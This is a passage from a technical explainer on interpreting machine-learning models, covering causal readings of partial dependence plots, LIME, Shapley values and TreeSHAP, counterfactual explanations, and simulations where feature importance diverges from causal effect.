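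Suppose that high blood pressure makes people more likely to take a certain drug and more likely to have a stroke. This creates the back-door path Drug ← Blood pressure → Stroke, which one blocks by including blood pressure. Now suppose that income affects both drug use and blood pressure, and that diet affects both blood pressure and strokes. There is then a second path:

Drug ← Income → Blood pressure ← Diet → Stroke

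Including blood pressure alone blocks the first path but opens the second, because blood pressure is a collider on the second. Adding either income or diet closes the second path again. Including more features is therefore not always safer, and no measure of accuracy shows which ones to include.

In an ordinary partial dependence plot, W is every other feature in the model. Analysts who choose features for accuracy have no reason to leave out effects of X, which often predict Y well. A model that includes these effects fails the first part of the criterion, even if it also includes every confounder.

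*Causal Perspectives on “Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables”* (Zhao, 2024) lists overlap among the formula's other conditions. Overlap means that each value of X must be possible for every combination of the other features. Where overlap fails, the data contain no outcomes from which to learn f(x, w), so the plot relies on extrapolation. If surgeons had never used the newer procedure on large stones, a forest would still predict its success rate on those stones.

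Zhao and Hastie conclude that a causal reading requires three things. The model must predict well, so that f is close to the real relationship. The analyst must know enough about the causes to draw a graph and confirm that it meets the criterion. And the plot must suit the question, with partial dependence for total effects and individual curves for direct ones. The analyst can test the first requirement on new cases, at least where there are data. The second is harder to test because it depends on knowledge from outside the dataset.

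### House prices in Boston

Zhao and Hastie's main example is the Boston housing data, which cover 506 areas. Two economists assembled the data in 1978 to estimate what people would pay for cleaner air. To read the partial dependence on nitrogen oxide pollution causally, Zhao and Hastie assume that pollution does not affect any of the other features and that those features block all the back-door paths.

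They trained a random forest and two other tree-based models. Predicted prices hardly changed with pollution until it reached about 0.67 parts per 10 million, and then dropped, whereas the economists' theory had assumed a smooth relationship. The forest's individual curves had similar shapes and all fell sharply at about the same point, so pollution interacted little with the other features in the model.

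Zhao and Hastie leave open whether the drop is causal, since pollution could be a proxy for an unrecorded variable. All three models are also built from trees, which naturally produce steps, so their agreement on a sharp drop is weaker evidence than if one were a smooth model. The first assumption is debatable too, because pollution could drive richer residents away and so raise the share of lower-status residents, which is one of the features. The plot would then leave out that part of pollution's effect on prices.

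The second feature is distance from Boston's employment centres. Prices rise with distance in the raw scatter plot but fall with distance in the forest's individual curves, mainly in areas very close to the centres.

Both can be right because they show different effects. The other features can hardly affect where an area is, so Zhao and Hastie take the raw relationship as the total effect of distance. This includes effects through mediators such as crime, which may be higher in the city and lower prices there. The individual curves hold crime and the other features fixed, so they show a direct effect: buyers seem to pay more for the area nearer to work when two areas are otherwise alike. Reading the curves this way also requires assuming that nothing unrecorded affects both the mediators and the price.

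In two other datasets, the plots suggested much smaller effects than the raw data. Among 398 car models, acceleration was strongly correlated with fuel economy, but its partial dependence curves were nearly flat, and their direction differed across the three models. Among 39,797 online news articles, those with the most emotional titles had up to 30% more shares, but the effect estimated from partial dependence was at most 10%. In both datasets, Zhao and Hastie assume that the feature of interest comes after the others in the causal order, so none of the others can be a mediator.

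They present all these results as hypotheses. They warn that partial dependence and individual curves should not replace a randomised experiment or a carefully designed observational study, partly because people who collect data for prediction seldom think about the back-door criterion.

### What a mediator does to the curve

A small example shows how much a mediator can matter. Suppose that parents' income affects a school's funding, and that both affect the salaries of its graduates:

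Funding = ½ × Income + random variation

Salary = 2 × Income + 3 × Funding

Suppose also that a model has learned the salary equation perfectly. Its partial dependence on income is 2 × Income plus 3 × the average funding, so the slope is 2. But if incomes rose by 1, funding would rise by 0.5, which would add another 1.5 to salaries, for a total effect of 3.5. The individual curves and the ALE curve also have a slope of 2, because they too leave each school's funding unchanged.

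The marginal plot has a slope of 3.5 because schools with richer parents also have more funding, so the plot combines the effects of income and funding. This makes it misleading for Apley's purpose, but here it gives the correct total effect of income on salary because nothing confounds the two. Training a new model on income alone would give the same answer.

If well-funded schools instead attract richer families, the arrow between income and funding points the other way, and funding is a confounder. The data and the model could be the same, but the total effect of income would now be 2, so partial dependence would be right and the marginal plot would be wrong. An analyst could not tell from the forest or its accuracy which of the two situations holds.

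### Causal dependence plots

*Causal Dependence Plots* (Loftus, Bynum and Hansen, NeurIPS 2024) makes the causal assumption an explicit input. The method needs a prediction function that one can run, a dataset of cases, and a causal model of the features, made up of a graph and equations like the one for funding. The causal model does not have to include the outcome, and for a single curve it only has to cover the feature under study and the features it affects.

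The total dependence curve shows the average prediction at each grid value x of a feature. To compute it, we set the feature to x for every case, use the causal model to work out how that case's other features would change, feed the result to the prediction function, and average the predictions over all cases.

Take a school with an income of 10 and funding of 6, which is 1 more than the equation predicts. The model's prediction is 2 × 10 + 3 × 6 = 38. If income rises to 14, the expected funding is 7, and the school keeps its extra 1, so its funding becomes 8. The prediction rises to 52. Three kinds of curve divide up this change:

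| Curve | Income | Funding | Prediction | Change per unit of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total dependence | 14 | 8 | 52 | 3.5 |
| Direct dependence | 14 | 6 | 46 | 2 |
| Indirect dependence | 10 | 8 | 44 | 1.5 |

Loftus and colleagues prove that the direct dependence plot is always identical to a partial dependence plot with individual curves. Ordinary partial dependence therefore shows the direct causal effect of a feature on the model's predictions, whatever the causal graph. The proof does not extend to the feature's effect on the outcome.

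Their own simulation, which also has income, funding and salary but with curved relationships, shows why that limit matters. As income goes from 0 to 1.5, its direct effect lowers salary by 2.25, while the extra funding raises it by 6.75, for a total effect of +4.5. A random forest trained on these data correctly produced a rising total curve, but its direct curve also rose slightly, even though the true direct effect is negative. Income and funding are strongly correlated, so the direct curve for income probably included some of the effect of funding. The forest's prediction errors showed no trend with either feature, so an ordinary check of the model would not have revealed the mistake.

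The total and direct curves can also slope in opposite directions in real data. Loftus and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the level of one protein in human cells from the levels of other molecules, and used a published causal graph of how the molecules affect one another. As the level of the protein PKA rose, the predictions rose in the total dependence plot but fell in the direct dependence and ALE plots.

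With a suitable causal model, the plots can show how predictions depend on a variable that the prediction function does not use. For example, an auditor could examine how race affects predictions through the features it influences. A partial dependence plot cannot show this if race is not an input to the prediction function.

A wrong causal model can give a misleading curve even when the prediction function is correct, as Loftus and colleagues found when they deliberately supplied the wrong graph in a simulation. They suggest drawing the curves for every plausible graph. For a forest that classified breast tumours, the algorithm they used to learn the graph from the data could not determine whether cell size affects cell shape or the reverse. They drew the curves for both directions and for no connection, and the apparent total effect of cell shape on the predictions changed with the choice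 of graph.

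## Explaining a single prediction with LIME, Shapley values and counterfactuals

Importance scores and effect curves summarise a model over many cases, but a patient or a loan applicant usually wants to know about one prediction. LIME fits a small linear model around the case, Shapley values divide the prediction among the features, and counterfactual explanations look for a small change to the case that would have altered the prediction. These methods can treat the model as a black box, so they work for both forests and neural networks. In their usual forms they do not use the recorded outcomes, so they can only show how the model behaves.

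### A small linear model around one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. A complicated function may be close to a straight line in a small enough region, so LIME approximates it only near the case x:

1. Create several thousand artificial cases by randomly changing the features of x.
2. Run the model on each artificial case z to get its prediction f(z).
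3. Give each artificial case a weight that shrinks with its distance D from x.
4. Fit a linear model g with only a few features to these predictions, so that errors on heavily weighted cases count most.

The weight is exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²), where σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. The fit minimises

Σ weight(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]²

and the coefficients of g are the explanation.

LIME can expose a model that predicts well for bad reasons. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it classified 94% of the held-out messages correctly. LIME showed that one of its predictions relied on words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject. The word occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism.

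The coefficients depend heavily on the width. For a case with x₁ = 4.5 and x₂ = 2, the earlier forest of two trees predicts 13. With x₂ still at 2, it predicts 11 when x₁ is below 3, 13 when x₁ is between 3 and 6, and 16 when x₁ is above 6. Suppose the artificial cases all have x₂ = 2 and equal weight, and are spread evenly on both sides of x₁ = 4.5. The fitted slope is 0 if they reach 1 unit to each side, 0.82 at 2 units, 0.94 at 3 units and 0.74 at 4.5 units. The forest's exact slope at that point is 0, so only the narrowest width matches it, but a slope of 0 doesn't show that the prediction changes nearby, at x₁ = 3 and x₁ = 6.

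LIME's standard version for tabular data divides each feature's range into four bins (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020, *Explaining the Explainer*). Its linear model uses only whether an artificial case falls into the same bin as the original case, so it does not fit a slope. If f is itself linear, the paper's formula for LIME's coefficient amounts to f's coefficient times the difference between two weighted averages of the feature, one inside the bin and one outside it.

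In a test on the function f = 10x₁ − 10x₂, which responds equally strongly to both features, LIME's coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1 with a width of 1. With a width of 0.53, the coefficient of x₂ was zero because the averages inside and outside its bin happened to be equal. But features that the linear function did not use got coefficients of about zero, and the coefficients stabilized when LIME drew enough artificial cases.

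Gaudel et al. (2022), in *s-LIME*, found similar problems with a random forest that classifies wines. The explanation of one wine changed with the width of the neighbourhood, and at a width of 0.1 every coefficient was zero. At that width, only artificial cases in the same bins as the wine have any real weight, so LIME can't compare them with cases from other bins. Gaudel et al. also point out that LIME's default width of 0.75 is given without justification.

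*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) compares several later variants of LIME, including OptiLIME, which searches for a neighbourhood width that makes the linear model both accurate and stable, and DLIME, which avoids random sampling. These variants make the choice of neighbourhood more systematic, but changing the neighbourhood still slightly changes what the explanation describes.

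### The Shapley formula

The game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed Shapley values in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied the idea to predictions under the name SHAP. SHAP treats the features as the group's members and divides among them the difference between the prediction and a baseline, usually the average prediction.

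Let v(S) be the expected prediction when only the features in the set S are known. With no known features, v is the baseline, and with all of them it is f(x). The Shapley value of feature j is

φⱼ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S with j) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set S of features that does not contain j, |S| is the number of features in S, and d is the total number of features. The difference on the right is j's contribution when it is added to S. The fraction in front is the share of all feature orders in which exactly the features in S come before j, so a Shapley value is a feature's average contribution over all orders.

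Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, have an example with two features. A tree predicts a disease risk of 80 for people with both fever and cough and 0 for everyone else. A quarter of people have both symptoms, a quarter have only fever, a quarter only cough and a quarter neither, so the baseline is 20. For someone with both symptoms:

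- If fever comes first, it raises the expected risk from 20 to 40, and cough raises it from 40 to 80.
- If cough comes first, it adds 20 and fever adds 40.

Each symptom adds 20 points in one order and 40 in the other, so each gets the average, 30. Lundberg and colleagues asked 34 people without special training to divide the 60 points, and an equal split was the most common answer.

An older method for trees, by Saabas, assigns credit using only the order of the tree's own splits. If the tree splits on fever first, fever gets a credit of 20 and cough gets 40. A second model predicts 10 more for anyone with a cough, and its tree splits on cough first. Cough has a larger effect in this model, yet its Saabas credit falls from 40 to 25, while its Shapley value rises from 30 to 35.

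Lundberg and Lee show that Shapley values are the only additive attributions that add up to the prediction, give nothing to absent features, and never fall for a feature when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. The proof establishes how to divide the credit once the numbers v(S) are known, but leaves open the important question of how a model that needs every input should produce a prediction from only some of them.

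The formula also takes a lot of computation, because 30 features form more than a billion sets. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP estimates the Shapley values from a sample of the sets. It is a form of LIME in which the linear model's inputs indicate whether each feature is present, and the sets are weighted so that the model's coefficients equal the Shapley values.

### A share of the distance from a baseline

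A Shapley value is in the units of the prediction, so readers can easily mistake it for an effect per unit of the feature. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee give the simple formula

φⱼ = bⱼ × (xⱼ − average of xⱼ)

Suppose predicted house prices rise by $2,000 per square metre and the average house has 100 square metres. The Shapley value of floor area is then +$40,000 for a house of 120 square metres, −$40,000 for one of 80, and zero for one of exactly 100. Another square metre would add $2,000 to the predicted price of each house.

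A feature can also have a positive attribution even when raising its value would lower the prediction. If predicted prices fall by $1,000 per year of age and the average house is 50 years old, a ten-year-old house gets +$40,000 for its age because it is newer than average. With f = x² and x spread evenly from −5 to 5, a case at x = −4 gets 16 − 8.3 = +7.7, although raising x there would lower the prediction.

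Analysts often rank features by averaging their absolute attributions over all cases. Like the forest's own importance scores, this ranking doesn't show whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction.

The scale of the prediction also needs checking, because an attribution of 0.5 means something very different in log odds than in probability. According to SHAP's documentation, its default attributions for a yes/no outcome are in log odds for the boosted-tree package XGBoost, but in probabilities for scikit-learn's random forests.

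### Two ways to fill in an absent feature

The usual way to compute v(S) is to keep the case's values for the features in S, fill in the others with values from the data, and average the predictions. Marginal filling-in draws the filled-in values from the whole dataset, while conditional filling-in draws them only from cases that match this case on the features in S. These names are easy to confuse with those of the effect curves, because when S contains one feature, marginal filling-in gives the partial dependence curve and conditional filling-in gives what Apley calls a marginal plot.

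The two agree if the features are independent. To see how far apart they can be otherwise, take a model that simply returns its first input:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁

Both features have mean 0 and variance 1. They are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.9, and both equal 1 in the case being explained. The prediction is 1 and the baseline is 0.

| Known features | Expected prediction, marginal | Expected prediction, conditional |
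|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0.9 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

Only the third row differs. Marginal filling-in ignores x₂ when it draws values of x₁, so their average stays at 0. Conditional filling-in draws x₁ from cases with x₂ = 1, where its average is 0.9. Averaging over the two possible orders gives these attributions:

- Marginal: x₁ gets ½(1 + 1) = 1, and x₂ gets ½(0 + 0) = 0.
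- Conditional: x₁ gets ½(1 + 0.1) = 0.55, and x₂ gets ½(0.9 + 0) = 0.45.

Conditional Shapley values give nearly half the credit to a feature the model never uses. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) contains closed-form formulas for linear models with two correlated features, which give the same numbers.

### The dispute over filling-in

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations. These are hard to estimate, so they approximated them with marginal expectations, which is correct if the features are independent. Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal version is the right definition. To find out what an input does to a program, one sets it and lets the other inputs vary as they normally would. This is an intervention on the program, and the marginal expectation is its average result. They wrote partly to stop other researchers from trying to improve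 SHAP by estimating the conditional expectations more accurately.

Rozenfeld also argues that the conditional version behaves as though each feature caused the other, when the two are only known to be correlated. If x₁ caused x₂, one could give all the credit to x₁, for a split of 1 and 0. If x₂ caused x₁, one could credit x₂ with everything it reveals about x₁, for a split of 0.1 and 0.9. The conditional attribution, 0.55 and 0.45, is the average of these two splits.

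The main argument for conditional filling-in is that the marginal version tests the model on cases that cannot exist. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) gives an example from census data, where someone listed as "never married" can be assigned the relationship "husband" from another record. A forest's predictions for such people are as arbitrary as those for the pregnant men that ordinary shuffling produces. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) presents this and other shortcomings as compelling evidence against the marginal version, and offers two ways to learn the conditional version from data.

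Dishonest developers can exploit the impossible cases. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes how Slack and colleagues built models that discriminated against real people but did not discriminate on the artificial cases that Kernel SHAP generates, so the explanations made the models look fair.

Giving credit to a feature the model does not use can also be useful, for instance to an auditor checking whether information about race reaches the model's predictions through postcodes. If race is not an input, its marginal attribution is always zero, but its conditional attribution can be nonzero.

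Kumar and colleagues call the choice a catch-22 because both versions have serious drawbacks. The marginal version depends on how the model extrapolates. In their example, a dataset's third feature is the product of the first two. Filling in the third feature separately almost always breaks this rule, so the explanation depends on predictions the model was not trained to make.

The conditional version requires a model of how every set of features relates to the rest, up to 2ᵈ distributions. Its results also depend on which features the analyst includes. Suppose the dataset in the example above also contains an exact copy of x₂, which the model does not use either. The conditional attributions become 0.40 for x₁ and 0.30 each for x₂ and its copy. Together, the two unused features now get more credit than the only feature the model uses, although no prediction has changed.

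*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that neither version is right in general. Marginal attributions are truer to the model, and conditional ones are truer to the relationships in the data. *Rational Shapley Values* (Watson, 2022) similarly treats each way of filling in features as suited to a different question. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) takes a middle position by setting the inputs from outside, as Janzing and colleagues do, but counting only the realistic cases that result.

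The marginal version of Shapley values better shows which features the model uses, because a feature that cannot change the prediction gets zero. Its weakness in practice is that it can rely on unrealistic artificial cases, but analysts can partly check for this, for example by looking at how many of those cases resemble real ones. The conditional version can give credit to features the model doesn't use, and better estimates won't remove that credit because it follows from the definition.

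### What TreeSHAP computes

TreeSHAP, which Lundberg and colleagues introduced in 2018, makes Shapley values fast enough for everyday use with forests and boosted trees. A direct calculation takes time proportional to

T × L × 2ᵈ

for T trees with up to L final cells each. TreeSHAP follows all the sets of features down each tree at once, which replaces 2ᵈ with the square of the tree's depth. It explained a prediction from 1,000 trees of depth 10 with 100 features in 0.08 seconds.

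The original version fills in absent features using the tree. At a split on a known feature, it follows the case's branch. At a split on an absent feature, it follows both branches and weights them by the number of training cases that went each way. This method is named "tree_path_dependent" in the SHAP software. It is meant to approximate conditional filling-in, but it uses only the information stored in the trees. In the example above, the trees would never split on x₂, so x₂ would get zero.

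This shortcut makes the result depend on how a tree is built as well as on what it predicts. Suppose the two symptoms in the fever example usually occur together: 40% of people have both, 40% have neither, 10% have only fever and 10% have only cough. The baseline is now 32. If the tree splits on fever first, the path-dependent method gives fever 36 and cough 12. If it splits on cough first, the two values swap. The two trees make identical predictions, and the marginal and conditional methods would both give each symptom 24.

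*On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) constructs two trees that compute the same function, yet path-dependent TreeSHAP ranks their features differently. In an example in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024), a feature's attribution is positive for one such tree and negative for the other.

The alternative setting, "interventional", fills in features marginally from a background dataset. SHAP's documentation suggests using 100 to 1,000 background cases. Since version 0.47, SHAP by default uses this method if the analyst supplies a background dataset and the path-dependent method if not. Two analysts with the same forest can therefore get different explanations if only one of them supplies background data.

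### An intervention on the inputs

SHAP's documentation says that the interventional setting handles dependent features "according to the rules dictated by causal inference". Those rules apply to the computer program, because the intervention overwrites an input without changing the real feature.

The model that returns x₁ shows what this leaves out. Suppose the outcome really does equal x₁ on average, and that x₁ affects it directly. The correlation between x₁ and x₂ could still have several causes:

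| How the features are related | Effect on the outcome of raising x₂ by 1 | Marginal attribution of x₂ | Conditional attribution of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ causes x₁ | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 |
| x₁ causes x₂ | 0 | 0 | 0.45 |
| A third variable causes both | 0 | 0 | 0.45 |

In the first row, x₂ might be salt intake and x₁ blood pressure, with stroke risk as the outcome. Eating less salt would lower the risk, but interventional SHAP gives salt intake zero credit because the model uses only blood pressure. Conditional SHAP gives salt intake some credit, but would give it the same amount if it had no effect. Some Shapley variants use a causal graph to distinguish these situations.

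Marginal attributions can also credit features that have no effect on the outcome, such as ice cream sales in a model that predicts drownings. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024) use this example in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* to show that changing a model's input does not, in general, reveal a cause.

They also prove that the average prediction changes with a feature if and only if that feature is a direct cause, provided that the data include every relevant variable, no feature is an effect of the outcome, and the model has learned the true probabilities exactly. The proof also assumes that independence in the data always reflects the causal graph, which rules out effects that happen to cancel. Even under these conditions, an indirect cause such as salt intake would show no effect. If some relevant variables are unobserved, the average prediction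 can also change with some features that are not causes.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation identifies a change to the inputs that would have altered the prediction. A rejected loan applicant might learn that the model would have approved the loan if her income had been $5,000 higher. Watson writes the search as finding the closest case x* to the original x that has a different prediction:

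x* = the z with the smallest distance d(x, z) such that f(z) ≠ f(x)

If the prediction is a number, the search can instead require it to change by a chosen amount. The resulting counterfactual shows which way to move a feature and how far, which an attribution does not. People affected by a decision often want this kind of advice, which researchers call recourse.

Which counterfactual is closest depends on how the analyst measures distance. In the forest of two trees, a case with x₁ = 2.5 and x₂ = 2 has a prediction of 11. Suppose the person it describes needs at least 16. Raising x₁ to 6 is enough, and so is raising x₁ to 3 and x₂ to 5. The second change is smaller in straight-line distance (3.04 against 3.5), but the first alters only one feature. If x₂ is the person's age, they can't act on the second. Watson objects that most methods use distance to measure how difficult a change is,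 although the difficulty depends on who has to make it.

Both solutions also lie exactly on a cut, because a forest's prediction changes only at cuts. Retraining the forest on slightly different data could move that cut and so change the nearest counterfactual. Watson doubts that small differences in distance mean much when the measurements, the training data and the search are noisy. Offering many counterfactuals avoids relying on a single one, but leaves the applicant with dozens to compare.

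A counterfactual explanation may reliably show how to change a prediction without showing how to improve the outcome. In the gum disease example, a model without good data on smoking might use yellow fingertips to predict disease. "Your predicted risk would have been low if your fingertips had not been stained" would then be a correct counterfactual explanation. Cleaning the fingertips would lower the predicted risk but would not help the gums. Giving up smoking would help the gums, but the prediction might not change until the stains faded.

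Changing the prediction and changing the outcome can also be different goals for a loan applicant. Suppose people with savings accounts default less often because they have steadier incomes. Opening an account could then turn a rejection into an approval without making the applicant any more likely to repay. The approval may be all she wanted, but she and the lender still face the original risk of default.

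Real changes to one feature also affect others. An applicant who takes a better-paid job to gain the extra $5,000 also resets her length of employment, and a model that uses that feature may reject her again. Watson distinguishes explanations of a model, which can vary each input separately, from explanations of the whole system, which must include these effects. Only the second kind can support advice about what to do, and it requires causal knowledge that the model does not contain.

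Watson's proposal combines counterfactuals with Shapley values. Standard SHAP compares each case with the average of the data, but an applicant may want to know why her credit score is average instead of good, or how she differs from people of similar age and income. Computing Shapley values against only the relevant comparison cases answers these questions. The attributions then have a different baseline, so they are not comparable with ordinary SHAP values.

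### How often explanations disagree

Different methods often explain the same model differently. Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (cited in Sarpong and Commey, 2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*).

*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compared the overall feature rankings from SHAP and LIME in a study of credit risk. Eight features appeared in both top tens, but their order agreed only moderately (a Spearman correlation of 0.52, which is not statistically significant for so few features). LIME's top feature ranked eleventh in SHAP. The paper argues that averaging the two rankings would not produce a consensus, because the result depends on how the analyst puts the scores on a common scale.

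Small choices in preparing the data can also change an explanation. According to *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), earlier work had established that SHAP is sensitive to how the data represent a feature, for example as exact numbers or as bins, and that LIME is sensitive to its own random sampling. Someone who sees only the explanation cannot tell a meaningful difference from an artefact of such choices. The paper therefore compares the effect of binning one feature with how much explanations vary when only the random seed changes.

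Another source of disagreement is the choice of model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared models with equivalent predictions on 20 datasets. In 76.8% of the pairs, SHAP's three most important features differed in at least one place, and in 8.0% the models shared none of the three. The first figure was 87.6% when one model was tree-based and the other linear. TreeSHAP gives the same result every time for a given model and case, so random sampling did not cause these differences. SHAP may have described each model correctly, so the finding is a problem mainly for readers who treat an explanation of one model as a fact about the applicant or the patient.

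*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features by importance can be faithful, stable and complete when features are correlated and equally accurate models rely on them differently. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are near-copies, and one model relies more on x₁ while an equally accurate model relies more on x₂. A faithful ranking puts x₁ first for the first model and x₂ first for the second. A stable ranking stays the same if retraining produces the other model. A complete ranking always puts one of the two first. A computer has checked the proof in the proof language Lean. Analysts can avoid this conflict by averaging over many models and reporting near-copies as tied. A random forest already averages over many trees, and an informal argument in the paper suggests that this reduces the imbalance between such features.

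### Formal limits of attribution

*Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) shows that both LIME and Shapley values can credit features that are irrelevant to a prediction, even when all the features are independent and the calculations are exact. In a simplified version of the paper's example, a model returns x₁ if x₃ is negative and x₂ otherwise. Suppose all three features have mean 0, x₃ is negative half the time, and a case has x₁ = 1, x₂ = 4 and a negative x₃. The prediction is 1, and changing x₂ would not affect it, but the Shapley values are 0.75 for x₁, 1 for x₂ and −0.75 for x₃.

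The irrelevant feature has the largest positive share because the formula also averages over sets in which x₃ is unknown. In those sets, the model might be using x₂, whose value of 4 raises the expected prediction. The shares correctly divide the difference between the prediction and the baseline, but they do not show how the model behaves around this case. Amoukou and Brunel propose grouping cases in which removing each feature has a similar effect on accuracy, then reporting refit importance within each group.

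Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a more general limit in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. It applies to SHAP and any other method that meets two conditions. The attributions must add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline, and when a model is a sum of separate curves, one per feature, the method must credit each feature according to its own curve. A user may want to learn from the attributions how the prediction changes near a case, for example whether raising a feature would raise or lower it. If the model could be any member of a rich class, such as neural networks, no rule for reading the attributions can guarantee better results than random guessing.

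A model with one feature shows why. The attribution is the prediction minus the average prediction, so if these are 10 and 4, the attribution is +6. It stays +6 whether the function is rising, falling or flat around the case, as long as those two numbers don't change. Bilodeau and colleagues prove their theorem for models that can represent many piecewise linear functions. A forest produces only step functions, but the one-feature argument applies to those too.

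The theorem concerns guarantees over all models in the class, and SHAP may do better on the models people actually train. Simple models are also an exception. If a user knows that a model is linear, its attributions reveal its slopes for any case that is not exactly average. But Bilodeau and colleagues report failures in experiments on eight standard datasets, and found the mistaken inference in published medical research. A study of clinical trials had concluded that eligibility criteria with Shapley values near zero had no effect on the estimated benefit of a treatment. A value near zero does not rule out an effect, because contributions of opposite sign can cancel.

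They recommend starting from the question and running the model to answer it. To find out whether a higher income would change a loan decision, one can enter several higher incomes and look at the predictions. Comparing predictions with and without a watermark on an X-ray shows whether it affects the diagnosis. These checks show directly how the model behaves, without a formula for dividing credit among the features.

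## Where predictive importance and causal effect disagree

Even a correct explanation of an accurate model can mislead people about causal effects. A feature's importance can be too high or too low relative to its causal effect, or have the wrong sign, depending on how the variables affect one another, which of them the dataset records, and how cases enter the dataset.

### A kidney disease model with known causes

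Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, built a simulation in which one accurate model is misleading in all three ways. In the simulation, hypertension, age and diabetes each raise the risk of kidney disease directly. Smoking raises it only by causing hypertension. Diabetes also leads doctors to prescribe insulin, which has no effect on the kidneys in this simulation. Age and kidney disease both make a hospital stay more likely.

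Carriero and colleagues trained boosted trees (XGBoost) on 20,000 simulated hospital patients to diagnose kidney disease from four features: smoking, hypertension, age and insulin prescription. The dataset does not record diabetes. They tested the model on another 100,000 patients. Its AUROC was 0.80, which means that it gives a random patient with kidney disease a higher risk than a random patient without it 80% of the time. The predicted risks also matched the actual frequencies well. The researchers then used TreeSHAP to explain the predictions for all the training patients, with 5,000 of them as background data.

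| Feature | True effect on kidney disease | SHAP result |
|---|---|---|
| Insulin prescription | None | Ranks first and raises predicted risk |
| Age | Raises risk | Lowers predicted risk |
| Smoking | Raises risk through hypertension | Ranks last |

Testing the model on new patients could not reveal these discrepancies, because they came from the same simulated hospital and the same associations improved its predictions there too.

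### Smoking: a cause that ranks last

Smoking's importance is too low because, in this simulation, smoking affects the kidneys only through hypertension. Among patients with the same blood pressure, smokers are no more likely to have kidney disease than non-smokers, so adding smoking to a model that already includes hypertension improves its predictions little or not at all. If the hospital had not recorded blood pressure, smoking's importance would have been higher, although its effect on the kidneys would have been the same.

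Removing a mediator does not always shift its importance to the original cause. In Vowels's simulation with eight features, raising X by 1 raises the outcome by 2, entirely through D. Another feature, G, is an effect of D and does not affect the outcome. When Vowels removed D and the near-copy of the outcome, G rather than X stood out in the forest's impurity importance, because G contained most of the information in D. After Vowels also removed G, a linear regression and a neural network both gave X high importance, but the forest's scores were still hard to predict from the causal graph. With real data, an analyst would also need to know that G is an effect of D before deciding to remove it.

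### Age: the wrong sign in a hospital

Age has the wrong sign because the dataset contains only hospital patients. Being in hospital is a collider, since both age and kidney disease make it more likely. Older patients are in hospital for many reasons, while a young patient is more likely to have a serious condition such as kidney disease.

A hypothetical example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose half of the people with kidney disease are in hospital, whatever their age. Among people without it, 2% of the young and 20% of the old are in hospital.

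| | Young | Old |
|---|---|---|
| People | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| People with kidney disease | 100 (2%) | 300 (6%) |
| Hospital patients with kidney disease | 50 | 150 |
| Hospital patients without it | 98 | 940 |
| Share of hospital patients with kidney disease | 34% | 14% |

Kidney disease is three times as common among the old as among the young in the whole population, but less than half as common among old hospital patients as among young ones. If only about 6% of old people without kidney disease were in hospital, the disease would be equally common in both groups of patients, and age would seem irrelevant. Selection can therefore hide an effect as well as reverse it.

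Carriero and colleagues would consider keeping age in the model if doctors will use it in similar hospitals, because the negative association is real there and improves the predictions. An unexpected sign therefore doesn't prove that a model is faulty. But the model would probably predict poorly in the general population, and the negative association doesn't show that ageing protects the kidneys.

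### Insulin: high importance without an effect

Insulin's importance is too high because diabetes is missing from the data. Suppose 10% of patients have diabetes, and 30% of them have kidney disease, compared with 5% of other patients. If 40% of patients with diabetes take insulin and nobody else does, the rate of kidney disease is 30% among insulin users and about 7% among everyone else. A model without data on diabetes can use insulin as a substitute for it. Carriero and colleagues expect that recording diabetes would remove most of insulin's importance. They also warn that stopping insulin would not prevent kidney disease and would probably make patients' health worse.

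An unmeasured common cause can inflate a variable's importance, but it can also hide a real effect or reverse its apparent sign. Popular brands probably hid a real effect in the earlier example of toy car prices.

*Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article in SHAP's documentation, describes a model of customer retention whose three most important features are the discount offered, advertising spending and the number of bugs the customer reported. Customers who use a product every day will probably find more bugs than those who have almost stopped using it. Bug reports could therefore predict that a customer will stay, even though adding bugs would drive customers away.

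### Staff numbers and energy use

A feature that has no effect on the outcome can have substantial importance in a model even when the training data include their common cause. Zapata Gonzalez (2026), in *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models for Decision Support*, simulated a factory in which batch size affects both the number of workers and energy use, but the number of workers has no effect on energy use. The training data covered 8,000 batches and included batch size, so an ideal model would not have needed the number of workers. Yet the number of workers had substantial importance in the models trained on all the features. In the XGBoost model, it ranked third by SHAP, after batch size and productivity.

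Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data, left out batch size entirely. Its formula for energy use included productivity and staff numbers. On new batches produced in the usual way, its errors added up to only 0.7% of total energy use. When Zapata Gonzalez calculated what would happen if every batch had 300 units, the formula's error rose to 42%, because its predictions could not respond to a change in batch size.

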